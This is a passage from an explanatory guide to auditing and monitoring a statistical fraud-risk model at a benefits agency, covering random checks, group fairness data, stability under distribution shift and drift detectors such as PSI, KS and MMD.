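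The Department for Work and Pensions does something similar with its model for early benefit payments. It sends staff a random sample of low-risk requests, partly to monitor missed fraud, and combines them with randomly chosen high-risk ones. By this comparison, the model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection at identifying fraudulent requests in 2024–25. Yet in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, told Parliament that it had no formal random enquiry programme for these payments and could not give precise fraud figures. The department inferred from wider statistics that fraud was between £0 and £60 million. Its sample may have been too small to measure missed fraud, even if it was large enough to show that the model beats random selection, but an outsider can't tell without knowing the sample's size.

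### Small groups and unequal chances

The margin of error in percentage points depends mainly on the number of checks, so a small group needs roughly as many checks as a large one for the same margin. Platform workers submit 660 of the 9,000 unflagged applications, and 60 of those 660 contain a missed error. A random sample of 200 unflagged applications includes only about 15 from platform workers. In roughly one month in four, none of those 15 will contain an error, and the agency would estimate that it misses no errors in the group it handles worst.

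It can *oversample* the group by drawing 50 platform workers and 150 other applicants:

| Monthly draw | Period | Margin on all 300 missed errors | Margin on platform workers' 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with equal chances | One month | 224 | 97 |
| 200 with equal chances | Six months | 91 | 40 |
| 50 platform workers, 150 others | One month | 229 | 53 |
| 50 platform workers, 150 others | Six months | 94 | 21 |

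Oversampling nearly halves the margin of error for platform workers and barely affects the overall margin, but the agency must then weight its results. Each platform worker in the sample represents about 13 files, and each of the other applicants represents about 56. An analyst who skipped the weighting and multiplied the sample's error share by 9,000 would report about 400 missed errors instead of 300. Because the weights depend on each file's chance of selection, the log must include it. Oversampling works only for groups the agency thought of beforehand and can identify in its files.

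The agency can also make a file's chance of being checked depend on its score. Suppose the 2,000 unflagged files with the highest scores contain 200 of the missed errors. If staff check 100 of those files and 100 of the other 7,000, they will find about 11 errors instead of seven, and the overall margin of error falls to 201. But each error found among the low scores counts as 70 in the estimate, so one unusual file can change the estimate a lot.

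The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about 15,000 randomly drawn tax returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, with the chance of selection varying by income class (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022). Separate audits target suspicious returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, the paper that describes these audits, used data from the random audits of 2006 to 2014 to test whether one programme could serve both purposes. Choosing only the returns with the highest predicted underpayment raised plenty of revenue but gave substantially biased estimates for the whole population. Even a little random selection greatly reduced the bias. A method that gave riskier returns a higher but known chance of selection raised comparable revenue and removed the bias, though its estimates varied more from sample to sample.

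### What random checks cost

Of the 200 applicants drawn each month, about 193 have no material error, and the agency had no reason to suspect any of them. The random checks raise the number of needless investigations from 700 to 893 a month and add a fifth to the investigators' work. If staff instead spent that time on the 200 files just below the threshold, they might find about 32 errors rather than seven.

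Critics say the IRS's random audits burden honest taxpayers. These audits are more intrusive than ordinary ones because they cover nearly every line of a return rather than particular issues. Henderson and colleagues report that the number of random audits has been falling and that the IRS is under pressure to reduce it further.

The agency can reduce the burden by paying people while it checks them and by starting with records it already holds. But if a lighter check detects only 70% of errors, the agency will estimate 210 missed errors instead of 300, and a larger sample will not correct this underestimate.

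Checking more files doesn't always help. Deng simulated audits on three sets of financial data and found that too few audits delayed when the model could safely act alone, while too many used up the staff time that automation was supposed to save. In one dataset the model could handle 81% of events, but staff still had to review 43% of all events because they did audits as well as the cases left to them.

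I think a modest sample is still well justified, because without one the agency could miss 600 errors a month and believe that nothing had changed.

The case for random checks weakens as investigations become more intrusive. An agency that investigates by visiting people's homes would need a better reason to visit applicants chosen at random.

### Recording who belongs to which group

The city agency can measure how it treats platform workers because applicants state how they earn their money. It has no record of applicants' ethnicity or religion, and asking for this information would create a sensitive file on people who depend on the agency for income.

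The Department for Work and Pensions asks claimants optional equality questions and analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% answer. Too few of the claimants its model flagged did so, so the only legally protected characteristic it measured was age, which it could calculate from dates of birth. It separately compared nationalities and found that the model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Staff rejected about the same share of referred requests in both groups, so the share of all requests that were referred and then approved was also more than twice as high for non-UK nationals.

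In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which oversees the rights of EU citizens in Britain, reported that the department had shown it confidential information about the model, which assured it that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor. This is consistent with the gap the department found between nationalities, since the model's other inputs may differ between them. A characteristic still needs to be recorded somewhere even if the model doesn't use it, because the department could not have found the gap without knowing people's nationality.

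Asking the sensitive questions only of people in a random sample limits the file to a few hundred people a month, but the groups in it will be small, and those who decline to answer may differ from those who reply.

An agency could also guess group membership from a *proxy*, such as a surname or postcode, but wrong guesses can distort the comparison. Suppose 12% of a minority and 6% of everyone else face a needless investigation. If only 60% of the people identified by the proxy as members of the minority belong to it, and wrong guesses are unrelated to who gets investigated, the measured rate for the minority is 9.6%. The gap then appears to be less than four percentage points instead of six. If wrong guesses depend on something that also makes investigation more likely, such as living in a particular district, the measured gap can be too large or too small. The Department for Work and Pensions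 found no direct proxies for the characteristics on which it lacked data, and it warned against treating a reported illness as equivalent to a disability.

A third option is for a trusted outside body, such as a national statistics office, to hold the group data. The agency sends it coded case numbers and outcomes, and receives only totals for each group. This keeps ethnicity out of the investigators' files, but the two organisations need a reliable way to match their records, and totals for very small groups can reveal individuals. When a gap between groups appears, the agency can't look up which applications produced it, so it has to ask the outside body for further breakdowns by income, form or model version.

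## Testing how much data change a system can bear

The city agency knows the outcomes of 10,000 applications from the trial month, and before launch it can use them to simulate changes that haven't happened yet. The easiest change to simulate is a new mix of applicants. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) does this by keeping the model fixed and weighting each labelled case by its group's new share divided by its old share. The delivery company's arrival would double platform workers' share of applications and cut employees' share by a fifth, so the agency counts each platform worker's file as 2 and each employee's as 0.8. This gives the 12.4% error rate calculated earlier.

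That works for a change somebody has thought of, but the agency also wants to know about unforeseen changes. It has set a tolerance of three percentage points on its overall error rate, so the limit is 13%. It can assume a size of change and calculate how bad the results could get, or calculate the smallest change that could raise the error rate to 13%.

### The error rate on the worst share of cases

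To find the worst 30% of its cases, the agency ranks the four groups by error rate and takes cases starting with the highest. This selects all 1,000 platform workers and all 2,000 self-employed applicants. The agency handles 300 cases in each of these two groups wrongly, so the error rate for the worst 30% is 600 out of 3,000, or 20%.

This 20% is also an upper limit on the error rate in any future month in which no group's share of cases grows to more than 3.33 times its present share, provided the error rate within each group stays the same. The factor is 3.33 because a month made up entirely of the worst 30% of cases would multiply each group's share by at most 1/0.3.

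| Worst share | Who is in it | Error rate | Growth in any group's share that this covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Platform workers | 30% | Up to 10 times |
| 30% | Also the self-employed | 20% | Up to 3.33 times |
| 50% | Also two-fifths of employees | 14.4% | Up to 2 times |
| 60% | Also three-fifths of employees | 13% | Up to 1.67 times |
| 100% | Everyone | 10% | None |

A change in the mix of these groups can't make the agency exceed its limit as long as no group's share grows by more than two-thirds.

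Real changes are usually more selective than this. When a delivery company opens, the number of pensioners stays much the same. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the analyst choose a set of variables Z whose distribution must stay fixed and a set W that may vary. Everything else depends on Z and W as before. For a chosen share s, the worst-case error is

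the largest value of (1/s) × E[h(W,Z) × μ(W,Z)], subject to E[h(W,Z) | Z] = s

where E is an average over the labelled cases, μ is the expected error for cases with given values of W and Z, and h, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of those cases that goes into the subsample. The condition means that the subsample takes the same share s of cases at every value of Z, which keeps the fixed variables as they were.

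Suppose the agency fixes the share of pensioners and lets the type of work vary among everyone else. The worst 30% must now include 600 files from pensioners (30% of them) and 2,400 from the other 8,000 applicants (also 30%). Those 2,400 files come from all 1,000 platform workers and 1,400 of the self-employed. There are 300 errors among the platform workers, 210 among the self-employed and 30 among the pensioners. That makes 540 errors in 3,000 files, or 18% instead of 20%.

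The agency can read μ from a table when there are four groups, but with dozens of variables most combinations of values occur once or never, so Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate it. They split the data into parts and set one aside. On the others, they fit one model that predicts the error from W and Z, and another that finds the cut-off above which the worst share lies for each value of Z. They apply both models to the part they set aside, repeat this for every part and average the results. They then correct the average by the difference between actual and predicted errors among the selected cases. If the first model predicts an 18% error rate for cases whose actual rate is 20%, the correction adds two percentage points.

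Under their assumptions, the correction makes the estimate precise enough for ordinary confidence intervals even when the fitted models improve slowly as data are added, but it can't make up for a shortage of data. The smaller the worst share, the more labelled cases the analyst needs. A fitted model that smooths out a small group of bad results will also make the worst case look better than it is.

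### Checking the method against a second hospital

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model that diagnoses sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They used data from 278,947 emergency visits to one hospital and set aside 10,000 patients for the evaluation. To see what would happen if doctors ordered a laboratory test more freely for the same kind of patients, they held demographics and disease status fixed and let test orders vary.

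Doctors ordered the test for 11% of patients at the first hospital and 23% at a second hospital in the same network with similar patients. The worst-case subsample containing 39% of the first hospital's patients also had an ordering rate of 23%. The model's estimated accuracy on that subsample was roughly equal to its actual accuracy at the second hospital, which was well within the 95% confidence interval.

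This is encouraging, but it is one match between two related hospitals. Accuracy is also a crude measure when only 2.1% of patients have sepsis, because a model that never diagnosed it would be right 97.9% of the time.

The subsamples also showed that accuracy would fall most at hospitals where doctors tested so widely that a test order was no longer a sign of illness. Doubling the ordering rate did little damage by itself. A reviewer could use this to write a warning label for hospitals that test nearly everyone.

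### The smallest change that breaks the tolerance

Nobody at the agency knows whether to prepare for a group's share growing by half or tripling, but they can more easily say what error rate they could accept. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (Namkoong, Ma and Glynn, 2022) therefore starts from that limit and defines a system's *stability* as the size of the smallest shift that raises its error rate to the limit. The paper compares this with an older argument that smoking causes lung cancer, which researchers found credible partly because any hidden factor that could explain the link away would have had to be unrealistically strong.

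They measure the size of a shift by its *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a change in the mix of groups this is

D = sum over groups of q × ln(q / p)

where p is a group's present share and q its new share. D is zero if the mix stays the same and grows as the two mixes diverge.

To find the mix with the smallest D among those with an error rate of 13%, the agency multiplies each group's share by e^(λr), where r is the group's error rate as a fraction, and scales the results to add up to 100%. This *exponential tilt* moves weight towards the groups with the highest error rates. The agency only has to find λ, the strength of the tilt. The error rate is just under 13% at λ = 4 and reaches the 13% limit at about λ = 4.02.

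| Group | Error rate (r) | Present share (p) | p × e^(4.02r) | New share (q) | q × ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 6% | 50% | 0.64 | 40.3% | −0.087 |
| Self-employed | 15% | 20% | 0.37 | 23.1% | 0.034 |
| Platform workers | 30% | 10% | 0.33 | 21.1% | 0.158 |
| Pensioners | 5% | 20% | 0.24 | 15.5% | −0.040 |
| All | | 100% | 1.58 | 100% | 0.065 |

The agency's stability is therefore about 0.065. The agency can check this figure without the last two columns, because the smallest D also equals λ × 0.13 − ln(1.58).

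Platform workers account for most of the change because their share roughly doubles. Doubling it to exactly 20%, with an equal drop in the share of employees and no other change, produces 2.4 of the three points. Their share would have to reach 22.5% to use up the tolerance this way, and D would then be 0.075. The tilt uses up the tolerance with a smaller shift because it also adds some self-employed applicants and removes some pensioners.

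A divergence of 0.065 limits how likely the tilted mix is to arise by chance. If the agency drew 100 applicants at random from the old mix, the probability of getting a group as difficult as the tilted one would be at most e^(−100 × 0.065), or about 0.15%. For 10,000 applicants, it is practically zero. If the agency sees such a mix, the people applying have changed.

The number is more useful for comparing systems. Namkoong and colleagues trained three kinds of model on 2015 data from an American health survey to predict whether a low-income person had seen a doctor in the previous two weeks. All three were wrong about 15% of the time. The researchers then calculated how far ten core variables, such as health status and working hours, would have to shift to raise the error rate to 44%.

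| Model | Error rate in 2015 | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 14.87% | 0.638 |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.709 |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.965 |

The boosted trees had the lowest error rate in 2015 but also the lowest stability. Their performance fell substantially on data from later years, up to 2018, while that of the other two models held up. The boosted trees had relied too heavily on the number of home visits people received from health professionals, which changed a lot over time. An analyst who looked only at error rates in 2015 would probably have chosen this model.

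The stability scores were less useful for comparing the other two models. Logistic regression scored much higher than the random forest, but the two models performed about equally well in later years. Estimates become less reliable when the limit is far above the normal error rate, because they depend on the few cases with the highest expected errors.

### Missing and damaged inputs

To simulate a broken data link, the agency corrupts copies of its labelled files and runs the unchanged model on them. Reweighting can't simulate this fault because it doesn't change what the files contain. The agency can still calculate the model's errors on the corrupted copies, because a recording fault doesn't change an applicant's circumstances, so the old outcomes remain correct.

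*Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), a paper on detecting anomalies in tables of data, lists four kinds of damage to try at several strengths. At the agency, random noise in the numbers would resemble typing mistakes, and missing values would resemble a failed link to the payroll register. Multiplying a column by a constant reproduces the error that arises when the software reads weekly incomes from the online form as monthly. Moving cases into an "unknown" category has the same effect as a new form would if it had no box for platform work. Once the system is running, staff can add the faults they encounter.

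Researchers often test a system by removing values at random. *FlagGAM* (2026) trained each model on clean data, then hid 25% or 50% of the entries in the test files and measured the drop in AUROC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A model that starts with a low score has less room to fall, so a small drop does not by itself show that it copes well with missing data. *Data Language Models* (2026), a developer's benchmark of its own product, raised the share of missing values in steps to 70%. Even a rival method designed for missing data fell from 0.93 to 0.81 over that range.

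Missing values in real data are rarely random, however. In *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined 398 public census tables with more than 1,100 incomplete columns. In 91% of those columns, the other entries in a row predicted very accurately whether the value was missing.

The same amount of damage can produce different test results depending on which files it affects. Suppose the agency erases the income in 1,000 of its 10,000 files. If it picks them at random, errors among them rise from 100 to 300, and the overall error rate goes from 10% to 12%, which is within the tolerance. If it instead simulates a failure of the link that supplies platform workers' earnings, all 1,000 damaged files are theirs. Errors among them rise from 300 to 650, and the overall rate reaches 13.5%, which exceeds the tolerance.

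Zhu and colleagues built a program, SAVAGE, that searches for the most harmful pattern of data errors. It first tries different links between columns, such as wages going missing for people without insurance, and then adjusts the details of each link to do the most damage. The user can rule out patterns that would never occur in practice. Corrupting around 5% of the data with the patterns SAVAGE found severely reduced performance, far more than random errors did. But the researchers tested whole pipelines, in which software cleans the data and trains a model on them. The result therefore applies mainly to an agency that retrains its model, and less directly to one whose finished model receives damaged files.

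### Changing the values and the case mix together

The two kinds of change can happen together, as when a new online form confuses applicants in the same month that a delivery company opens. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) covers both. Its method can alter the values in a record or give the record more weight, with a separate penalty for each. Among the combinations of changes that raise the model's error to a chosen limit, it finds the one with the smallest total penalty. If the penalty for altering values is infinite, only the case mix can change, and the method reduces to the kind of measure that Namkoong and colleagues use.

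One study tested the stability of neural networks that predicted income, health insurance and deaths from COVID-19. Some of the networks had been trained to resist altered values, and others had been trained with an emphasis on the hardest cases. Each type was more stable than the other against the change it was designed for, and on the income data both were more stable than a network with ordinary training. An organisation therefore needs to know which kinds of change its model is robust to.

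The method can also alter one input at a time. The income models were particularly sensitive to the entry recording whether someone was American Indian. In a comparison of racial groups, one network's accuracy dropped from 82% to 72% for the group it served worst. Retraining it to resist changes in the American Indian entry alone improved the worst group's accuracy more than doing the same for all the racial entries. The evaluation used only 2,000 records, so some of the groups were probably small.

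The method's weak point is the choice of penalties for the two kinds of change, because there is no natural way to compare changing someone's recorded income by €100 with doubling the weight of their file. An agency that uses the method should try several ratios between the penalties and report them all.

*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) tests a model by moving the average of an input to a chosen value, while altering the records as little as possible, and checking how the predictions change. The alteration is measured by the *Wasserstein distance*, which is based on how far records must move, at a minimum, to turn one set into another. On a standard dataset about who earns more than $50,000 a year, shifting age or years of education changed nearly 10% of the predictions. On a set of clothing photographs, brightening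 the pictures changed almost 20%.

These are changed predictions, which may or may not be mistakes. A person who is ten years older might really earn more, and there is no true outcome to check because the older person is hypothetical. The agency can use the test bench to find out which inputs its model depends on, but not whether the error rate would exceed 13%.

When the only requirement is a new average, the smallest change that meets it is to add the same amount to every value, which can produce unrealistic data. The factory closure described earlier lowered average income by €100 because 1,000 more applicants had no income. The test bench would instead subtract €100 from each of the 10,000 incomes, leaving the 1,000 people who already had nothing with minus €100. The tester has to add a rule against negative incomes, but even then the test would simulate a small pay cut for everyone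 rather than a closure.

Whoever chooses the shift can pick one that makes the model look better. Monteiro and Loubes raised the average capital gain in the income data without regard to sex, and the model's treatment of women and men then looked more equal, although its decision rule hadn't changed. They call the misuse of this effect *fairwashing*, and an agency has good reason to record, before it sees any results, which shifts it will test.

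### Where these tests can mislead

Reweighting methods can't cover people who are missing from the data. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that some events in an intensive care unit never happen in an emergency department, so emergency records can't show how a model would perform in intensive care. If the city council opens the benefit to students, the agency has no student files to weight. Their present share p in the formula for D is zero, which makes the divergence infinite.

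Reweighting also assumes that each group's error rate stays the same, but concept drift can change those rates. The agency can still calculate how far each one could rise before the overall rate reaches 13%. With the present mix, that happens if the rate rises from 6% to 12% for employees, from 15% to 30% for the self-employed, from 30% to 60% for platform workers, or from 5% to 20% for pensioners. Each limit assumes that nothing else changes. The new rules on business costs or the doubling of platform workers alone would leave the overall rate below 13%, but together they would raise it to 14.8%.

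Limited staff can have a similar effect. *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) found in experiments on school admissions that when places are limited, a change in the mix of applicants also reduces a model's accuracy within each group, because one applicant's result depends on who else applies. With the tilted mix, the city agency's model would flag about 1,345 applications a month instead of 1,000. If investigators could handle only 1,000, the agency would have to raise the threshold, and the error rates in the table would no longer apply.

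The choice of what to let vary can affect the result more than the data do. Suppose the agency lets the weight of every file vary separately instead of weighting whole groups. The smallest shift that reaches 13% then gives more weight to the files the system handled wrongly, whichever group they belong to, and D falls from 0.065 to about 0.005. The system looks 14 times as fragile, but the shift doesn't match any event that anyone could describe or watch for. Allowing too little to vary is also dangerous. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) warns that if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes, the worst case will look too good and create false confidence.

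There is still little evidence on whether simulated changes resemble real ones. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) compared simulated changes in medical images, such as a different scanner, with real data containing those changes. In one set of comparisons, the simulation correctly predicted in 83% of cases whether performance would rise or fall. That is better than guessing, but the result may not hold for benefit files.

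### Writing down an operating range

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that no model can handle every shift, so it is more useful to establish which kinds and degrees of shift a particular model can handle. The agency records this in an *operating range*, a written list of the conditions under which it has reason to expect an error rate of at most 13%.

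| Condition | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Platform workers | Up to 18% of a month's applications | Reweighted trial month |
| Self-employed | Up to 21% of a month's applications | Reweighted trial month |
| Workload | Up to 1,300 flags a month, with the threshold unchanged | Error rates hold only if staff investigate every flag |
| Income data | All links working; staff handle files with missing income without a score | Test with erased incomes |
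| Benefit rules | As in the trial month | Reweighting can't represent new rules |
| Applicants | The four groups in the trial month | No data on anyone else |

The first limit is 18% rather than 20% because the group error rates are estimates. The worst mix the table allows is 18% platform workers, 21% self-employed and 61% employees. Its estimated error rate is 12.2%, with a margin of error of 0.7 points, so the upper end is just below 13%. With platform workers at 20% and employees at 40%, the estimate is 12.4% and the upper end is 13.1%. The worst permitted mix would also produce about 1,270 flags, which explains the workload limit.

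The agency can set alarms on its live inputs at these limits. When a month falls outside them, staff should first recalculate the error rate with that month's actual shares, because it may still be acceptable. For example, if platform workers reach 20% but the self-employed fall to 15%, with employees at 45% and pensioners at 20%, the estimated error rate is just under 12%. If the upper end of the new estimate is above 13%, staff can handle platform workers' applications without the model until random checks show how it is performing. A change in the benefit rules or a new group of applicants is more serious, because the agency has nothing to recalculate from and needs new labelled cases before it relies on the model for the people affected.

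The range limits only the error rate. With platform workers at 18%, needless investigations of them would rise from 240 to 432 a month. The head of benefits should see that number before approving the range.

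## Detecting change in the incoming data

The city agency waits about three months for most of its outcome labels, but it has the inputs as soon as somebody applies, so it can compare new applications with the trial month long before it knows how well the model handled them. A *drift detector* is a procedure that makes this comparison and raises an alarm when the difference passes a limit.

### Rules for single records

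The simplest checks need no statistics. A *schema* lists the fields a record must have and the kind of value each may hold, and a range rule sets a minimum and a maximum. The agency's rules might reject a negative income, an unknown type of work or a reply from the payroll register that is more than a week old. These rules work well for faults that produce impossible values, and a single bad record is enough to trigger them. Software can generate some of the rules. Naveed and colleagues give the example of TensorFlow Data Validation, which learns a schema from data and then looks for anomalies.

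HMRC could have exposed the Home Office's five-year search on the first day with a rule against travel records older than 12 months. The share of matching records hardly changed, so it gave little sign of the problem. But a rule catches only the problems its author thought of. If the software reads an applicant's weekly income of €250 as monthly, no range rule would catch the error, because €250 is a possible monthly income. To notice it, the agency has to compare many records at once.

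### The population stability index

Banks usually make this comparison with the *population stability index* (PSI). The analyst divides an input into bins, which can be ranges of a number or categories such as type of work, and calculates

PSI = sum over bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

where p is a bin's share of the reference data and q its share of the new data. PSI is zero when the shares are identical. It equals the divergence D used earlier for stability, calculated in both directions and added up.

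Here is the calculation for the tilted case mix that raised the agency's error rate to its 13% limit:

| Group | Old share (p) | New share (q) | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 50% | 40.3% | −0.097 | −0.216 | 0.021 |
| Self-employed | 20% | 23.1% | 0.031 | 0.144 | 0.004 |
| Platform workers | 10% | 21.1% | 0.111 | 0.747 | 0.083 |
| Pensioners | 20% | 15.5% | −0.045 | −0.255 | 0.011 |
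| PSI | | | | | 0.12 |

The last column is useful in itself, because it shows that platform workers account for about two-thirds of the total.

A common rule of thumb, repeated in *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, treats a PSI above 0.2 as a significant change. An agency that set its alarm at 0.2 would get no warning here, although its error rate has risen from 10% to 13% and used up the whole tolerance. Credit scorers often use two thresholds instead, 0.10 for further investigation and 0.25 for rebuilding the model. The lower one would have caught this case, but only by luck. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces both thresholds to an example in a 1994 book by Edward Lewis, who didn't connect them to any particular size of shift or to sampling error.

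PSI also does not distinguish shifts that raise the error rate from shifts that lower it. If platform workers fell from 10% to 2.4% of applicants and employees made up the difference, PSI would again be 0.12, but the error rate would drop to 8.2%.

A large drift can matter even less than that. Suppose the city closes its service counters and the share of people who apply online rises from 50% to 90%, giving a PSI of 0.88 for this input, more than four times the alarm line. If the same people are applying and the model gives almost no weight to how they apply, the error rate stays at 10%. Leest and colleagues note that measures of drift correlate only weakly with actual loss of performance. A short delay in updating one important input may do much more harm than a failed link that empties a whole group of columns.

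### Detectors for numbers and for combinations of inputs

PSI also depends on how the analyst draws the bins. *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards* (du Pisanie and Visagie, 2020) gives an example with ten bins of 10% each, whose shares then alternate between 5% and 15%. The PSI is 0.275, which is high enough to reject the model. Merging neighbouring bins in pairs reduces it to exactly zero.

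For numbers such as income, the *Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (KS) works without bins. For every possible value, it compares the share of old records at or below that value with the share of new ones, and takes the largest gap. In the month when applications with no recorded income rose from 1,000 to 2,000 out of 10,000, the gap was 10 percentage points. If nothing had changed, two batches of this size would differ by more than 1.36 × √(1/10,000 + 1/10,000), or about 1.9 points, at most 5% of the time, so the change is real, whatever caused it. The test doesn't suit categories with no natural order, such as type of work.

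With enough data, the KS test also detects trivial changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) compares two samples of 100,000 customers, with 50% men in the first and 50.5% in the second. The *p-value*, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed, was 0.15%. Nearly any analyst would call that statistically significant, though few banks would care about a change this small.

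Both PSI and KS usually examine one input at a time and can miss a change in the relationship between inputs. Suppose 10% of the agency's applicants are platform workers and 10% have irregular earnings. In the trial month, 9% of all applicants are in both groups, but later only 1% are. Each group still makes up 10% of applicants, so a detector that checks each input separately finds no change.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole records. The analyst chooses a measure of similarity between two records, called a kernel, and calculates

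MMD² = average similarity within the old data + average similarity within the new data − 2 × average similarity between old and new

With the simplest kernel, which scores a pair of records 1 if they are identical and 0 otherwise, the example works out at 0.8004 + 0.6724 − 2 × 0.7236, or about 0.026. To check whether this could be chance, the analyst repeatedly pools the old and new records, splits them at random and counts how often the result is at least as large. MMD suits cases where several related inputs may change together, but its result depends heavily on the kernel and doesn't show which input changed.

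A *classifier* can also be trained to tell old records from new ones, then tested on records not used in training. An AUROC clearly above 0.5, the level of guessing, means the two periods differ, and the inputs the classifier relies on show where. The result depends on the type of classifier. A plain logistic regression, which adds up a separate effect for each input, would score 0.5 on the platform workers' example because neither column has changed by itself, while a decision tree that used the two inputs together could reach about 0.61.

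### Why small batches raise false alarms

Even if the world stands still, 50 applications will never match the reference data exactly, and PSI adds up every accidental difference. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, sets out the theory. With no drift, PSI divided by (1/n + 1/m) follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins, where n and m are the sizes of the two samples. The average of that distribution equals its degrees of freedom, so

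average PSI with no drift ≈ (bins − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

With ten bins, 50 new cases and a very large reference set, the expected PSI when the data have not changed is 9/50, or 0.18. This is just below the alarm threshold of 0.2, and PSI for a single input exceeds that threshold about 35% of the time even without any change.

A fixed line therefore means different things at different sample sizes. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each setting, using ten bins and the line of 0.25 at which credit scorers rebuild a model:

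| New cases | Alarms with no shift | Alarms with a moderate shift |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.6% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0.0% | 0.03% |

The same moderate shift sets off an alarm more than half the time in a small batch and almost never in a large one. The researchers chose a shift whose true population stability index (PSI) is 0.1, which is below the alarm threshold, so an alarm occurs only when sampling noise, which is greater in small batches, pushes the measured PSI above it.

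Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, tested what this does to daily monitoring. Singh used Adult Income, a standard dataset of about 30,000 people with 14 inputs, and simulated 30 days of new batches drawn from the same data as the reference, so every alarm was false. Singh ran five detectors, each with five random seeds: PSI with ten bins and a limit of 0.2, KS, MMD, a related method called least-squares density difference (LSDD), and a logistic regression classifier that raised an alarm at an AUROC of 0.6.

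| Detector | Alarm days, batches of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

PSI gave a false alarm every day with batches of 50 and none with batches of 300 or more. A detector may give few false alarms only because it rarely detects any change. Singh also shifted people's ages gradually, by up to 20 years, in batches of 200. KS detected the largest shift on 90% of the days, PSI on 84%, LSDD on 74% and the classifier on 46%. MMD never detected it, which Singh attributes to the default kernel.

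The general lesson agrees with the theory, but this is a single-author preprint on one dataset, and some of its details are inconsistent. Singh reports that a stricter limit, corrected for the number of inputs, substantially reduced false alarms for KS, MMD and LSDD, but in the full results the corrected and uncorrected figures are identical for all three at every batch size. The correction divides 0.05 by 14, which is about 0.0036, but Singh gives the result as about 0.007. Singh also claims that the correction reduces sensitivity, but reports no detection rates with the correction applied.

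The uncorrected KS figures also look odd. If an alarm on any of 14 independent inputs counted, a 5% limit should give false alarms on about 15 of the 30 days, but Singh found fewer than one. Perhaps the software applied a correction in both runs. PSI gave more alarms than expected. With batches of 100, the chi-square formula predicts about seven alarm days even if any of the 14 inputs can trigger one, but Singh found 29. Bins with few or no cases could explain the excess. I wouldn't conclude from this experiment that a batch size of 200 is safe for other data.

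### Testing many inputs at once

If the agency tests 14 inputs a month, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^14, or 51%, provided the inputs are independent. Testing every day raises that monthly chance further.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the p-value limit by the number of tests. The agency then flags an input only if its p-value is at most 0.0036 instead of 0.05, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. But the agency also misses more real changes. Suppose platform workers rise from 10% to 15% of applicants and the agency tests a batch of 200. It would notice the change about six times in ten at the 5% limit, but only about three times in ten after the correction.

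Ba proposes a less strict method, the *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The analyst ranks the 14 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/14, the second with 0.05 × 2/14 and so on, then flags every input up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold. If the three smallest are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.009 and the rest are above 0.05, Bonferroni flags only one input and Benjamini-Hochberg flags all three. This suits an agency that can investigate an occasional false alarm. Testing fewer inputs does not reduce sensitivity for those that remain.

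### Choosing windows, inputs and limits

The *window* is the period whose applications go into one comparison. A shorter window gives earlier warning but more noise. The agency receives about 333 applications a day, so with ten bins and the trial month as reference, daily PSI would average 0.03 without drift. Platform workers submit about 33 a day, so daily PSI for them alone would average 0.28 even without drift.

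*Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures for Credit Risk Model* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) recommends using the chi-square formula only when the smaller sample has at least 400 cases and every bin has an expected count of at least five. The agency needs 12 days to collect 400 platform-worker cases. If a bin is empty in one sample, PSI is undefined, and the analyst can merge bins or switch to *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each sample with the average of the two. In the paper's simulations, Jensen-Shannon divergence raised fewer false alarms than PSI, but with 200 cases in each sample it detected a real change 27% of the time, compared with 32% for PSI.

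The PSI also depends on the reference period. If platform workers gain one percentage point a month at the expense of employees, comparing each month with the one before gives a PSI of about 0.001. Comparing with the trial month gives 0.09 after ten months. The agency therefore keeps the trial month as its fixed reference and uses the previous month only to spot sudden breaks. To account for regular seasonal changes, it also needs to compare each month with the same month a year earlier, once it has that data.

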